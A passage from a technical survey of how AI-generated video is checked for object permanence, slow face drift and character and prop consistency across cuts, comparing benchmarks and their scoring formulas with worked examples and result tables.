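| Model | Static, in view | Static, out of view | Moving, in view | Moving, out of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
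| GEN3C | 96.0% | 84.0% | 96.1% | 87.1% |
| TrajectoryCrafter | 99.6% | 81.6% | 99.7% | 77.8% |
| Argus | 99.3% | 84.1% | 99.0% | 62.4% |
| CogNVS | 99.3% | 42.0% | 99.8% | 62.0% |
| Imagine360 | 98.2% | 34.2% | 98.1% | 25.8% |
| 4DGT | 97.0% | 16.0% | 96.2% | 3.9% |

The models score similarly while the object is visible in the input, but once it leaves, their scores range from 3.9% to 87.1%. A test that covered only visible objects would show almost none of this difference.

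He, Averbuch-Elor and Ma suggest that models do better if they project what the input showed into the new view before filling in the rest, as GEN3C and TrajectoryCrafter do. CogNVS also does this but scores far lower, so the explanation is at least incomplete. The researchers also suspect that the main objects stay in view in most training videos, which would give models little training in keeping track of objects that are out of view.

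The real reference videos, scored the same way as a control, had permanence of at least 99.6% in every category, so the scoring rarely loses a real object. However, clips in which tracking failed or the object was very large or very small had already been discarded, and nothing blocks the view of the remaining objects. The error rate would probably be higher in a crowded café.

A small test on longer videos suggests that the problem grows with time. 4DGT produced something SAM 2 could track in the out-of-view part of only three of ten sequences, each about 60 seconds long.

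### Swapping the parts and asking people

A score built from other models may depend on which models its designers chose. To test this, He, Averbuch-Elor and Ma replaced one component at a time on 200 of the videos and ranked the 12 models again. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the new permanence ranking and the original one:

| Replacement | Out of view | In view |
|---|---|---|
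| SAM 2.1 Tiny as tracker | 0.993 | 0.944 |
| SAM 3.1 as tracker | 0.930 | 0.776 |
| XMem, an older tracker | 0.993 | 0.790 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | 0.972 | 0.888 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | 0.993 | 0.916 |

Replacing the model that finds the object in the first frame made almost no difference, with correlations of 0.951 or higher. The out-of-view ranking is stable because the gaps between models are so large. The in-view rankings change more, probably because many of those scores are within a few points of each other. Two trackers could produce the same ranking while disagreeing about many individual frames, so these results are weak evidence of how reliable a flag on a single clip would be.

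The human study also compares rankings. Participants watched two generated videos beside the reference and a second copy of the reference with the target object highlighted. They then chose the generated video that contained the object for longer. He, Averbuch-Elor and Ma excluded participants who preferred a generated video to the real one in a control question, or who changed their choice when the same pair appeared in reverse order. That left 864 comparisons, 826 of which were usable for permanence.

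They then calculated how often each model won according to people and the automatic score. Across the 12 models, the Spearman correlation between the two win rates was 0.944 for permanence, 0.986 for appearance and 0.566 for position. The study mixed in-view and out-of-view segments, so it doesn't show how well the score matches people's judgments on the out-of-view segments, which are harder. Participants also had the reference to compare with, which an editor reviewing a new film would not have.

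Agreement on position may be lower partly because the correct position is ambiguous. A cyclist who leaves the picture may speed up, stop or turn, so a generated cyclist in a different place isn't necessarily wrong.

### Synthetic scenes with known hidden positions

Computer-made scenes can cover the cases that a 360-degree camera can't. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes WROP, a benchmark of object permanence and solidity built from 150 scene programs in the animation software Blender. Each clip lasts 120 frames and comes with the position of every object in every frame, even while the object is inside a tunnel or under a cup. The tested model receives the first half of the clip and a text description, and must generate the second half.

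Ninety of the programs test object permanence. In some, an object moves behind a barrier and should come out on the other side. In others, a screen passes in front of several stationary objects. The rest hide an object in a container, which may then move.

The return test can fail when the container hiding an object moves. In one scene, a ball lies under the front one of three identical cups on a turntable. The turntable makes half a turn, so the ball should now be under the cup at the back. In the video generated by Seedance 2.5, the table turns correctly, but the cup now at the front lifts to reveal the ball. A check that expects a hidden object to reappear where it was last seen would accept this video and flag a correct one. The check needs to track the cup and assume that the ball moves with it.

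Other failures are easier to catch. In Gemini Omni Flash's version of a scene where three balls enter parallel tunnels, the video ended with four balls. In Seedance 2.5's version of a scene with a row of three objects, a screen moved across an empty area while the original objects were still partly visible beside it. When the screen moved away, three objects appeared in the area that had been empty. A check that only tested whether all three objects were visible at the end would pass this video. Comparing the screen's mask with the objects' expected silhouettes would show that the screen had never covered them.

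Zhang, Yu and colleagues had 20 people score the models by comparing pairs of generated videos, rather than scoring them from the stored positions. The raters judged permanence together with natural motion and fit to the text. Of the 14 models, Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3 tied for first, followed by PWM-WROP, the paper's own model. PWM-WROP had trained on 1.5 million clips from the same 150 scene programs, so its rank is weak evidence that it can track hidden objects in other kinds of scene. The ranking is also based on only 361 comparisons, about 50 per model.

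The paper also measures similarity to the correct second half, but treats this as secondary. If a model just repeats the scene from before the event, its output can look very similar to the target without ever showing the hidden object coming back.

The stored positions may be most useful for testing the checks. A developer could run a permanence check on the correct clips, where any flag is a false alarm, and plot the false alarm rate against the number of frames each object is hidden. The developer could also erase an object while it is behind the screen and measure the share of these faulty clips that the check misses. Both results would probably be optimistic, because Blender scenes with a few clearly separate objects are easier to track than most generated films.

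## Measuring slow identity change within a long shot

A character can stay in full view for a whole shot and still look like a different person by the end. For example, the woman in the café might sit facing the camera while her jaw widens and her nose shortens, each too slowly to notice from one frame to the next. The tracker follows her throughout, and her face looks plausible in every frame. A check can detect the error only by comparing frames that are far apart, so its result depends heavily on which frames it compares.

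### How a face drifts

Many generators make a long video in pieces, continuing each time from what they have just produced. *Helios* (2026) explains that this causes drift because the generator learned from clean video but has to continue from its own imperfect output, so small errors build up. The generator also has a short memory, only about 1.5 seconds of video in the main set-up that *RECAP-Forcing* (Xu, Ding and Tu, 2026) tries to improve. Once the woman's original face has left that window, the generator bases each new face on a slightly altered one.

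Other methods generate overlapping segments together and blend the overlaps. Neighbouring segments match because they share frames, but the first and last segments share none. Zhang, Yang and Lim (2025) point out in *VideoMerge* that these two are in effect separate videos made from the same prompt. If they contain different faces, the blending smoothly turns one face into the other.

*EditYourself* (2026) lists typical signs of drift in faces: lost detail, over-smoothed or over-saturated skin, and changes in facial hair. *Custom Forcing* (2026) reports that a customized subject drifts towards a generic member of its category, so a distinctive terrier might gradually come to look like an average dog.

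### Four choices of reference

Let e₁ to e_N be the embeddings of one character in N sampled frames, each scaled to length 1, so the dot product eₛ·eₜ is the cosine similarity of frames s and t. Let a be the mean of the first q embeddings, b the mean of the last q, and m the mean of all N, each rescaled to length 1.

Now suppose the woman's embedding turns by one degree from each sample to the next, always in the same direction. After 60 such steps, or 61 samples, it has turned by 60 degrees. The four usual comparisons give very different results:

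| Reference | Formula | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous frame | 1/(N − 1) × Σ eₜ₋₁·eₜ, from t = 2 to N | 0.9998 |
| First frame | 1/(N − 1) × Σ e₁·eₜ, from t = 2 to N | 0.82 on average, 0.50 for the last frame |
| Early window against late window (q = 10) | a·b | 0.63 |
| Mean of the whole track | 1/N × Σ eₜ·m, from t = 1 to N | 0.953 |

Comparing neighbouring frames misses the change almost completely. Comparing each frame with the first works much better, but averaging those scores over the shot understates the change because the early frames still resemble the first. Every score also depends on that one frame, in which the woman may be blinking or half turned away. Comparing windows of frames reduces that risk but is slightly less sensitive. VBench's subject-consistency formula, applied to these embeddings, would average the first two rows and give 0.91.

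Comparing only early and late frames misses a change that reverses. When Zhang, Yang and Lim switched off parts of their method, one violinist's brown beard disappeared and came back, and a man with glasses turned into a man with curly hair and then back. Plotting similarity to the first frame over time would show both changes.

DynSC-Eval, the check that tracks every suitable object, includes several of these comparisons. For each track of at least 16 frames, Zhang and colleagues average the first few embeddings to make a reference. Endpoint drift is the cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between this reference and a similar average at the end of the track. Mean reference drift is the average distance from the reference over all frames, and worst-frame drift is the largest distance, which would catch the missing beard. Mean adjacent drift compares neighbouring observations after smoothing.

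Their results for three commercial generators show how differently the measures behave as clips get longer:

| Generator | Adjacent drift, 5 s | Adjacent drift, 15 s | Endpoint drift, 5 s | Endpoint drift, 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 0.096 | 0.107 | 0.267 | 0.334 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 0.252 | 0.331 |
| Kling 3.0 | 0.108 | 0.101 | 0.249 | 0.300 |

As videos get longer, endpoint drift rises by 20% to 31%, while adjacent drift hardly changes, or falls in Kling's case. Among the 60-second models, LongLive has the lowest adjacent drift (0.124) but higher endpoint drift than Helios (0.450 against 0.370). Some of the rise with length may be harmless, since objects have more time to turn or come closer to the camera.

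The table also shows why a check can't rely on a stricter threshold for neighbouring frames. A one-degree turn adds a distance of only 0.00015, while ordinary variation between neighbours is about 600 times larger.

A broken track hides drift in all four comparisons. If the tracker gives the woman a new identity number halfway through the example, her embedding turns by only 30 degrees in each half. The first and last frames of each half then have a similarity of 0.87, compared with 0.50 for the first and last frames of the unbroken track.

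### Does comparing with the mean resist drift?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the mean of the track as the reference in *MBench*, their benchmark of how well video generators retain what they have shown. They argue that comparisons of neighbouring frames are prone to gradual drift and that their score captures long-term stability.

The example supports only part of this. The mean-based score falls by 0.047, about 300 times as much as the neighbour score. But the similarity between the first and last frames falls by 0.5, more than ten times as much as the mean-based score. The drift also shifts the mean, which ends up halfway between the first and last faces, so no frame is more than 30 degrees from it. If the embedding turned by 90 degrees, the first and last faces would have a similarity of zero, but the mean-based score would still be about 0.90.

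A sudden change lowers the score more than a slow one. If the woman's embedding jumped by 60 degrees in the middle of the shot and stayed there, the score would be 0.87 instead of 0.953, even though her first and last faces would be the same in both cases.

*Face Consistency Benchmark for GenAI Video* (Podstawski, Kudelska and Wang, 2025) reports an average cosine distance of 0.103 between random frames in real videos of people who turn and nod, measured with ArcFace, the face model that MBench uses. That is an average similarity of 0.897. When all embeddings have length 1, the mean-based score equals the square root of the average similarity over all pairs of frames, including each frame paired with itself, so these real videos would score about 0.95. A real person moving normally would therefore get about the same score as a woman whose face has drifted by 60 degrees.

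### How MBench scores people

For its identity score, MBench samples 32 evenly spaced frames from the video, detects every face and computes ArcFace embeddings. It links the faces into tracks by comparing each new face with a track's latest embedding and with the running average of the track's embeddings. A face whose similarity to every existing track is below 0.15 starts a new track. MBench then applies the mean-based formula above to each track and averages the results.

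The linking rule suits slow drift, because a face that changes gradually always resembles the latest face in its track and so stays in that track. It handles abrupt replacement badly. If a stranger replaces the woman after 16 samples and the similarity between their faces is below 0.15, the rule starts a second track. Each track is internally consistent, so the score stays near 1.

A separate appearance score covers clothes, hair and accessories. SAM 2 marks the whole body, DINOv2 computes the embeddings, and the formula is the same. The score detects a coat that slowly changes colour, which a face model would miss.

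A vision-language model first checks whether each video contains the event that the prompt calls for, such as a person leaving and returning, and only videos that contain it get a consistency score. The published figure is the harmonic mean of that score and the percentage of videos that contain the event, so it is not a plain similarity score. For example, a generator with a consistency score of 95 that produces the event in 30% of its videos gets 2 × 95 × 30/(95 + 30) = 45.6.

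The eight generators that continue a video from text for about 25 seconds score from 16.95 to 43.92 on identity and from 41.64 to 64.37 on appearance. Because of the harmonic mean, a low score may reflect unstable faces or a generator that rarely makes anyone leave the frame.

Zhang and colleagues also collected human choices between pairs of videos. Across the eight generators, the Spearman correlation between human and automatic win rates was 0.86 for identity and 0.69 for appearance. For six generators controlled by camera or movement commands, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.81, respectively. These correlations compare whole generators, so they provide little evidence about slow drift in a particular shot.

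### Early against late, and crop against full frame

RECAP-Forcing is a method for extending a video generator's memory, and its tests include a direct measurement of drift. Xu, Ding and Tu wrote 20 prompts in which a distinctive subject stays on screen for a full minute, and generated five videos from each, with and without their method. They compared DINOv2 embeddings from seconds 2 to 8 with those from the last 10 seconds, for both the full frame and a crop around the subject. A vision-language model located the subject for the crop, with a 97% detection rate.

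| Compared region | Without RECAP-Forcing | With RECAP-Forcing | Pairs in which RECAP-Forcing scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full frame | 0.745 | 0.850 | 76% |
| Subject crop | 0.642 | 0.696 | 64% |

The improvement is about twice as large for the full frame as for the subject, probably because much of it comes from keeping the room, the light and the colours steady. The woman in the café may fill a tenth of the picture, so the full-frame similarity can stay high while her face changes. Only the crop comes close to measuring identity, and even it includes some background because it adds a 15% margin around the subject.

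For longer videos, Xu and colleagues measured retention, the similarity of each full frame to the first one. Without their method, retention fell to 0.63 after one minute and 0.61 after five. With it, retention was 0.81 at both times. They caution that normal movement lowers retention even in good videos, so only the gap between the scores with and without the method is meaningful. The size of that gap is uncertain, because in a separate test with 60-second videos, the method's retention at one minute was 0.88 instead of 0.81.

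The unmodified generator lost almost all similarity to the first frame within the first minute. Its subjects may have kept changing after that, because once a frame has little in common with the first, further changes may barely lower the similarity. *Custom Forcing* reports a similar pattern for similarity to a user's reference images, measured in 12 equal parts of the video. Without the paper's corrections for drift, similarity fell from 0.61 to 0.44 over 30 seconds, and from 0.59 to 0.41 over two minutes. To find when a character changed, a check should therefore also compare frames 10 or 20 seconds apart throughout the video.

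VBench's subject-consistency score does not show this drift. On one-minute videos from a different set of prompts, the unmodified generator scored 98.0 and the version with RECAP-Forcing scored 97.7. Yet when nine people compared videos from the two, they preferred RECAP-Forcing for consistency in 85.2% of 54 comparisons, with ties counted as half. One reason for the mismatch may be that nearly still videos score higher. Only 27.5% of the unmodified generator's videos passed VBench's threshold for motion, compared with 58.1% with RECAP-Forcing.

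### Comparing many pairs of frames

Podstawski, Kudelska and Wang avoid choosing a single reference. They generated 30 videos with each of four models, using prompts based on real videos that included head turns and vertical movement. In one test, they compared every frame with a representative frame. In the other, they compared 200 random pairs of frames from each video, skipping frames without a detectable face. They repeated both tests with six face models and applied them to the real videos as a baseline. These are the average cosine distances for random pairs with three of the face models, where lower means more consistent:

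| Source | VGG-Face | ArcFace | SFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real video | 0.080 | 0.103 | 0.112 |
| Runway Gen-3 | 0.249 | 0.244 | 0.164 |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.266 | 0.190 | 0.284 |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 0.510 | 0.322 | 0.447 |
| Vchitect-2.0 | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.480 |

The generators are from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but the real-video baseline is still useful. No one in the real videos changes identity, so their distances show how much ordinary movement alone shifts the score. The distances also depend on the face model. Runway's distance is three times that of real video with VGG-Face but only one and a half times with SFace, and ArcFace reverses the order of Runway and HunyuanVideo. A distance of 0.25 is therefore hard to interpret without a real-video baseline from the same face model.

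Random pairs have the same weakness as the mean. In the one-degree example, the average distance over all pairs is only 0.09, no worse than real video, because most pairs are fairly close in time. Grouping the pairs by the time between them would help, because similarity then declines steadily, from 0.98 for pairs 10 samples apart to 0.87 for pairs 30 apart and 0.50 for the single pair 60 apart. If a woman merely turned her head back and forth, similarity would rise and fall without this steady decline.

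In *Recast the Past*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) use selected pairs of frames to test whether a person looks the same after leaving the picture for at least five seconds. They compare each of 10 frames sampled before the absence with each of 10 sampled after the return, and average the 100 VGG-Face distances. The same method would work within a continuous shot. For the first and last 10 samples of the drift example, it gives a distance of 0.37, four times the average over all pairs.

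ReCam's developers tested video generators on 64 opening videos with 40 different people. Each generator had to continue the video and bring the person back. ReCam had an average face distance of 0.561. FramePack-F1, which keeps the first frame and the most recent ones in memory, had 0.400 when the person was visible in the first frame and 0.745 when the person entered later. A distance of 0.745 is above 0.68, the limit Ma and colleagues use for treating faces as the same person.

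That limit is lenient for a film, because a face can count as the "same person" and still differ far more than a real actor's face would within a shot. ReCam's distance of 0.561 passes, but it is seven times the distance between random frames of a real video. The comparison isn't exact, because the real clips contain no long absence.

### What changes the score when the person doesn't

Head pose can greatly affect face similarity scores. *DirectSwap* (2025) reports that two pictures of the same person can score no higher than pictures of different people when one of the two shows the face from the front and the other shows it tilted far up or down. Comparing pictures with matching poses restores a clear separation between same-person and different-person scores.

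A person's identity can also really change when their pose changes. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) report in *FaithfulFaces* that existing generators often distort a person's face when its pose changes greatly or something partly covers it. A low similarity between a frontal face and a turned one may therefore come from the face model, the generator or both.

If a woman faces the camera at the start of a shot and looks down at her cup at the end, comparing early and late frames may falsely indicate a new identity when only her pose has changed. If she looks up and down throughout the shot, comparing against the mean of the track is less sensitive to pose than comparing against the first frame alone.

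Expression and lighting can also shift an embedding. For this reason, *BEACON* (2026) uses a neutral, frontal frame as its identity reference, and *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) combines several reference pictures so that no single pose, expression or light dominates. Neither precaution measures how much each factor matters. Lighting is a particular problem in generated video because colour drift, which *Helios* describes as growing with the video's length, can lower the similarity of a face whose features haven't changed.

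Crop size matters because face models rescale each face to a fixed input size. If the woman walks away from the camera and her face shrinks from 200 pixels to 30, the enlarged crop contains far less detail, and the embedding may change for that reason alone. A tight face crop also omits evidence. *DirectSwap* adds a whole-head comparison because face embeddings underrepresent hairstyle and head shape. Face models also have trouble with drawn characters.

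A check can remove much of this variation by estimating head pose in every frame, discarding faces that are very small or blurred, and comparing late faces only with early ones in a similar pose and at a similar size. The same procedure should also be run on real shots to measure how low the similarity falls when identity does not change.

Slow drift can't be pinned to a single bad frame, so a useful flag includes two frames whose faces an editor can compare side by side. For example, a flag might read "Woman, frames 40 and 570, both facing the camera, face similarity 0.45; real footage rarely falls below 0.80."

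## Matching characters and props across cuts

When the café clip cuts to the closer camera, the cup jumps to another part of the picture and doubles in size, and the woman is out of view until she walks back in. A tracker relies on each frame resembling the one before it, so a check has to end every track at the cut, start new ones, and then use appearance to determine whether they show the same woman and cup.

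In *Segment Anything Across Shots*, Hu, Ying and Ding (2025) measured how badly cuts affect a tracker. They collected 100 edited videos with a cut about every three seconds and marked 174 objects in them. SAM 2's J&F was 21.4% lower on these videos than on MOSE, a difficult benchmark of single shots. The tracker usually detected when a cut removed the object from the picture, but its accuracy was below 27% when the video cut to a close-up or a new scene, or when the object entered the new shot late. The cut in the café clip combines a close-up with a late entrance.

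Hu and colleagues also built a tracker that detects cuts and stores small details, such as clothing or the markings on a vehicle, so it can find the object again. As with SAM 3's refresh, though, the tracker may mask a different red cup as if it were the original.

### Finding the cuts

A missed cut merges two shots into one, so the check never compares a character's appearance before the cut with their appearance after it. Dissolves are also a problem because their frames show two shots at once, and a blend of two faces may match neither.

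*MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well generators follow a shot-by-shot script, compared several cut detectors on 150 generated videos with 135 hand-marked transitions. The detectors were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. PySceneDetect, a common tool, scored 0.70 on hard cuts and 0 on gradual transitions. TransNet V2 scored 0.87 and 0.38, and a combination of two newer detectors and a vision-language model scored 0.95 and 0.86. For its face comparison, MSBench trims 0.1 seconds from both ends of each shot and discards shots shorter than 0.3 seconds.

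Sometimes there is no cut to find because the generator did not produce the one requested. This is common when both shots show the same place, as in the café. Kling 2.6 produced 11.5% of the requested cuts in such scripts, compared with 52.3% in scripts that changed location. Its successor, Kling 3.0, produced at least 97% of the requested cuts in both kinds of script.

### Listing who should appear

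The shot schedules in *EntityBench* cover 140 episodes with 2,491 shots, adapted from real films and other narrative media. An average shot has two characters and 1.6 objects. The script describes each character, object and location at its first appearance and afterwards gives only the name, so the generator has to reproduce its appearance without a second description. About 80% of character appearances are repeats of this kind. In the longest episodes, which have 50 shots, up to 48 shots can separate two appearances.

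Without a schedule, a check can group similar-looking tracks and treat each group as one character. *EntityBench* describes using this method to find the recurring characters in its source footage. The program compared face and body embeddings and never merged two tracks that overlapped in time within a shot, since one person can't be in two places at once. Embeddings alone still split characters into several groups, especially when their appearances were far apart, so a language model merged those groups. Objects were too hard to separate from their backgrounds to group this way, so a language model listed them instead.

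Grouping is riskier in generated video. If the woman's face changes at the cut, the program may put the new face in a second group and report two consistent women instead of one whose face changed. If the generator duplicates her within a shot, the program treats the duplicate as a separate character because of the rule against merging overlapping tracks.

### Finding each character and prop

EntityBench samples five frames from each shot and uses GroundingDINO to search them for each scheduled character or object by its description. It gives every box a score:

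score = c × σ((L − 100)/200) × σ((A − 2)/5), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here, c measures how well the crop fits the description according to CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text. L measures sharpness, and A is the percentage of the frame that the box covers. Suppose the woman fills 12% of two frames. In the first, c is 0.28 and L is 300, which gives a score of 0.28 × 0.73 × 0.88 = 0.18. In the second, c is 0.30, but motion blur lowers L to 20 and the score is 0.11, so the check keeps the first crop. However, neither the sharpness factor nor the size factor can fall below about 0.38, so if every view of her is tiny and blurred, the check still keeps one and uses it to evaluate her.

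A scheduled character or object is "absent" if the detector finds no box, "weak" if the best crop's CLIP match is below 0.20, and "present" otherwise. The presence score is the share of scheduled characters or objects marked "present". If the schedule lists the woman and a waiter and the check marks only the woman "present", the shot scores 0.5 for characters. A shot with no scheduled props gets no prop score, since a score of 1 would reward the generator when there was nothing to check.

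The woman can be present in a shot without looking as described, so Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the crop with the written description, judging face, hair, clothing and build. For an object, it judges shape, colour and texture, proportions, and details. It gives each crop a fidelity score, and only crops marked "present" that score at least 0.5 go on to the comparison across shots.

### Comparing appearances across shots

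EntityBench compares a character's crops in two ways. It measures the DINOv2 similarity between each crop and the average of all the character's crops, and it asks Gemini whether each crop shows the same character as the crop closest to that average. It submits one pair at a time because Gemini gave unreliable counts when it had to pick out the mismatched crops in a large set.

The two comparisons rank four generators very differently:

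| Generator | Characters present | Fidelity | DINOv2 similarity | Pairs judged the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityMem | 0.967 | 0.740 | 0.737 | 0.406 |
| StoryMem | 0.849 | 0.452 | 0.792 | 0.226 |
| HoloCine | 0.882 | 0.349 | 0.751 | 0.228 |
| CineTrans | 0.796 | 0.327 | 0.772 | 0.091 |

The last column counts pairs that the fidelity test rejected as if they were different. EntityMem, which prepares a portrait of every character before generation starts, is last on DINOv2 similarity and first on everything else. It is the paper's own method, and a Gemini 2.5 model helps choose and verify its portraits, so Gemini's scores for it may be too high.

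The script for one episode describes a long-haired blonde girl in a coat with a fur collar. StoryMem's version has a DINOv2 similarity of 0.875, almost the same as EntityMem's 0.883, but Gemini judged none of StoryMem's pairs to be the same character, compared with 71% for EntityMem. According to *EntityBench*, StoryMem generated generic faces that resemble one another but don't depict the girl in the script. The average of these faces is also generic, so every crop is close to it and the similarity score is high.

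A check can guard against this by also comparing crops of different characters. If the girl's crops have an average similarity of 0.88 to one another and 0.86 to crops of her sister, the 0.88 is little evidence that they all show the same girl. The same problem arises in the café scene when a customer wears a coat like the woman's. If a face in the second shot has a similarity of 0.62 to the woman's and 0.58 to the customer's, the check should report the match as uncertain.

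To check Gemini's judgments, three researchers judged 200 samples themselves. Gemini agreed with their majority on whether two crops showed the same character with a kappa of 0.94, within the researchers' own range of 0.80 to 0.96. The researchers saw crops the detector had already chosen, so the result doesn't measure how often the detector cropped the wrong person or missed the right one.

### How distance between appearances matters

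Gemini also rated the similarity of each pair of faces. This table groups the ratings by how many shots apart the two appearances were:

| Measure | 1–2 shots | 3–5 | 6–10 | 11–20 | 21–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityMem, Gemini's rating | 0.744 | 0.698 | 0.646 | 0.669 | 0.657 |
| HoloCine, Gemini's rating | 0.765 | 0.517 | 0.614 | 0.420 | No pairs |
| HoloCine, DINOv2 similarity | 0.760 | 0.720 | 0.762 | 0.795 | No pairs |

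HoloCine keeps faces similar across neighbouring shots but not across more distant ones, and this decline doesn't appear in the DINOv2 scores. The figures for distant pairs are rough because Gemini's 0.420 comes from 15 pairs and the corresponding DINOv2 figure from only five. The ratings also leave out faces that failed the fidelity test, so the real decline may be steeper.

CineTrans shows no such decline, but only because its ratings for neighbouring shots are already low, at 0.371. Props are less consistent than people. Gemini classified 9% to 20% of pairs as showing the same object, depending on the generator, when rejected pairs are counted as different.

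### MSBench's face score

A face model suits this comparison better than DINOv2, but it can give a low similarity when the same face appears in different poses. MSBench reduces this problem by comparing each face with its best match in the other shot.

The check first samples four frames per second and detects every face in them. For each person in the script, it sends up to six frames per shot to Qwen3.8, a vision-language model, with every face in a numbered box. The model also receives descriptions of that person and everyone else in the script, which helps it avoid choosing a lookalike. It returns the number of the matching face, or 0 if the person is absent.

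Raw face similarities across cuts are low even when nothing is wrong. Videos that people rated as fully consistent averaged only about 0.52. Podstawski and colleagues' real videos averaged about 0.90 with the same type of face model, so a threshold suited to those clips would flag many correct faces across a cut. MSBench converts each similarity x to a more readable scale:

f(x) = 1 − (1 − x)^2.569

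This conversion changes 0.3, a common threshold for accepting two faces as the same person, to 0.6, and 0.6 to about 0.9. It keeps similarities in the same order and left the score's agreement with people almost unchanged.

Suppose the woman faces the camera in one frame of the first shot and turns sideways in another. In the second shot, she faces the camera once and looks down once. The raw similarities might be:

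| First shot | Second shot, facing the camera | Second shot, looking down |
|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Turned sideways | 0.30 | 0.25 |

After conversion, the four similarities average 0.69. If each face is instead scored by its best match in the other shot, the two faces in the first shot score 0.95 and 0.60, and the two in the second score 0.95 and 0.67, for an average of 0.79. The sideways face still lowers the score because it has no good match, but the average no longer includes its similarity to every pose in the other shot.

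Using best matches also makes the score lenient. If the woman's face is right in only half of the second shot's frames, every face in the first shot can still have a good match. Only matching the second shot's faces back to the first lowers the score.

### Why some videos get zero

A single-shot video has no cuts, so it can't show whether a character looks the same after one. It would probably still score very well without a special rule, because a face usually resembles itself within one shot. MSBench therefore marks such videos as invalid and counts them as zero in the overall score. A video also gets zero if the check can't find the same person in at least two shots. The benchmark's developers justify this by noting that human raters consistently gave such videos low marks.

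They report the share of valid videos separately from the average score of those videos, because multiplying the two can hide what went wrong:

| Generator | Valid videos | Face score of valid videos | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 93.8% | 78.3 | 73.4 |
| VideoGen-of-Thought | 96.3% | 48.1 | 46.3 |
| Kling 3.0 | 77.8% | 58.6 | 45.6 |
| Wan2.2 | 32.1% | 74.5 | 23.9 |

VideoGen-of-Thought and Kling 3.0 get nearly the same result when the face-match score is multiplied by the share of videos that can be scored. VideoGen-of-Thought generates its shots separately and almost always shows a person in two of them, but the faces match poorly. Kling 3.0's faces match better, but fewer of its videos can be scored. It nearly always produces at least two shots, so the check probably didn't find the person twice in most of the videos it couldn't score. The person may have been missing, facing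 away or too small to recognize.

Wan2.2 has the second-highest face score of the 14 generators tested, but only a third of its videos could be scored, and those may be the easier ones.

The zero rule creates a sharp jump in the score. If the woman is the only person in a three-shot script and the check finds her in two shots, the score is the average for that one pair, with no penalty for her absence from the third. If the check finds her in only one shot, the score is zero.

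### Agreement with people's ratings

Five people rated face consistency in 108 videos, and their average ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the automatic face score (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.74). Some of this agreement may come from the zero scores, which the check can get right just by detecting that no comparison is possible.

Qwen3.8 checks bodies, clothes and props by processing the whole video, listing visible changes between shots, and giving a rating from 1 to 5. The rating excludes faces, so a video can score well even if a woman keeps her coat but gets a new face. Detecting that error requires the separate face score. On 152 videos, Qwen3.8's ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with people's ratings. When Huang and colleagues repeated the ratings with a different vision-language model, the two models' ratings also had a correlation of 0.46. A low rating for a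 single video is therefore a reason to check it, but doesn't prove that it contains an error.

### VideoMemory's character and prop measures

*VideoMemory* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler procedure, comparing the middle frame of each shot with the middle frame of the first shot. For characters, it finds all the faces in the frame and combines their DINOv2 embeddings into one. For props, a detector and a segmentation model search for the object by its description, and DINOv2 compares the regions they find.

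The benchmark makes matching easy by giving each story one character and one brightly coloured prop at least as large as a backpack. In the café, the combined face embedding would mix the woman with the customers, and the measure would miss the cup for the whole shot if a hand covered it in the middle frame. If the detector misses the cup in the first shot, the measure has no reference for the other shots. The character measure also relies on DINOv2, so a cast of generic faces could score well.

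If a generator makes fewer shots than the script has, the missing comparisons count as zero. For a script with n shots, the score is the sum of the available similarities divided by n − 1. For example, if a generator makes six of eight shots and all five similarities are 0.70, the score is 3.5/7 = 0.50.

The rule is less clear when the shot exists but the detector doesn't find the prop. Zhou and colleagues include only shots where the detector finds the prop, but they don't say whether they reduce the divisor to match. If they do, a missing prop doesn't lower the score; otherwise, it counts as zero.

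### One missing cup, two rankings

Suppose two generators each make a three-shot version of the café scene, and the schedule puts the cup in all three shots. The check compares the cup in the second and third shots with the cup in the first:

| | Second shot | Third shot | Missing shot skipped | Missing shot counted as zero | Missing shot flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
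| Video B | 0.90 | Cup not found | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 from one shot, one unresolved |

Video B ranks higher if the check skips the missing detection, and video A ranks higher if the check counts it as zero. If the check flags the missing detection instead, the ranking is undecided until someone looks at the third shot.

The score should depend on what the reviewer finds. If a waiter's arm hides the cup throughout the shot, there is nothing to compare, and 0.90 is a fair score for the cup's appearance. If the table is bare, the generator has made a permanence error, and video B shouldn't win just because a missing cup can't lower its average. If the cup is in plain view but the detector missed it, the reviewer can mark it by hand and complete the comparison. Video B then wins if the third cup's similarity is above 0.66, because (0.90 + 0.66)/2 = 0.78.

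Rankings can change depending on whether pairs that couldn't be scored are left out or counted as zero. Among the character pairs that passed EntityBench's fidelity test, Gemini judged 71.8% of StoryMem's to be the same, compared with 67.8% of EntityMem's. But only 31% of StoryMem's pairs could be scored, compared with 60% of EntityMem's. When the rest count as zero, EntityMem leads 0.406 to 0.226. For props, HoloCine scores twice as high as CineTrans on the pairs that could be scored (59.2% against 29.6%), but slightly lower when the rest count as zero (0.088 against 0.092).

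A score of zero is reasonable when a crop fails because it doesn't resemble the character, since that is the generator's mistake, but it is harder to defend when the check itself has failed. *EntityBench* records scored, skipped and failed comparisons separately, and within an episode it never counts a missing result as zero. However, its average for the whole benchmark divides by the total number of comparisons in all three groups, so a failed call to Gemini lowers the generator's score as much as a wrong face does.

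### Changes that the script calls for

A story may require a character's appearance to change between shots. If a woman wears a coat in shots 1 and 2 and an evening dress in shots 3 and 4, a check that compares all the shots will wrongly penalize the change of clothes.

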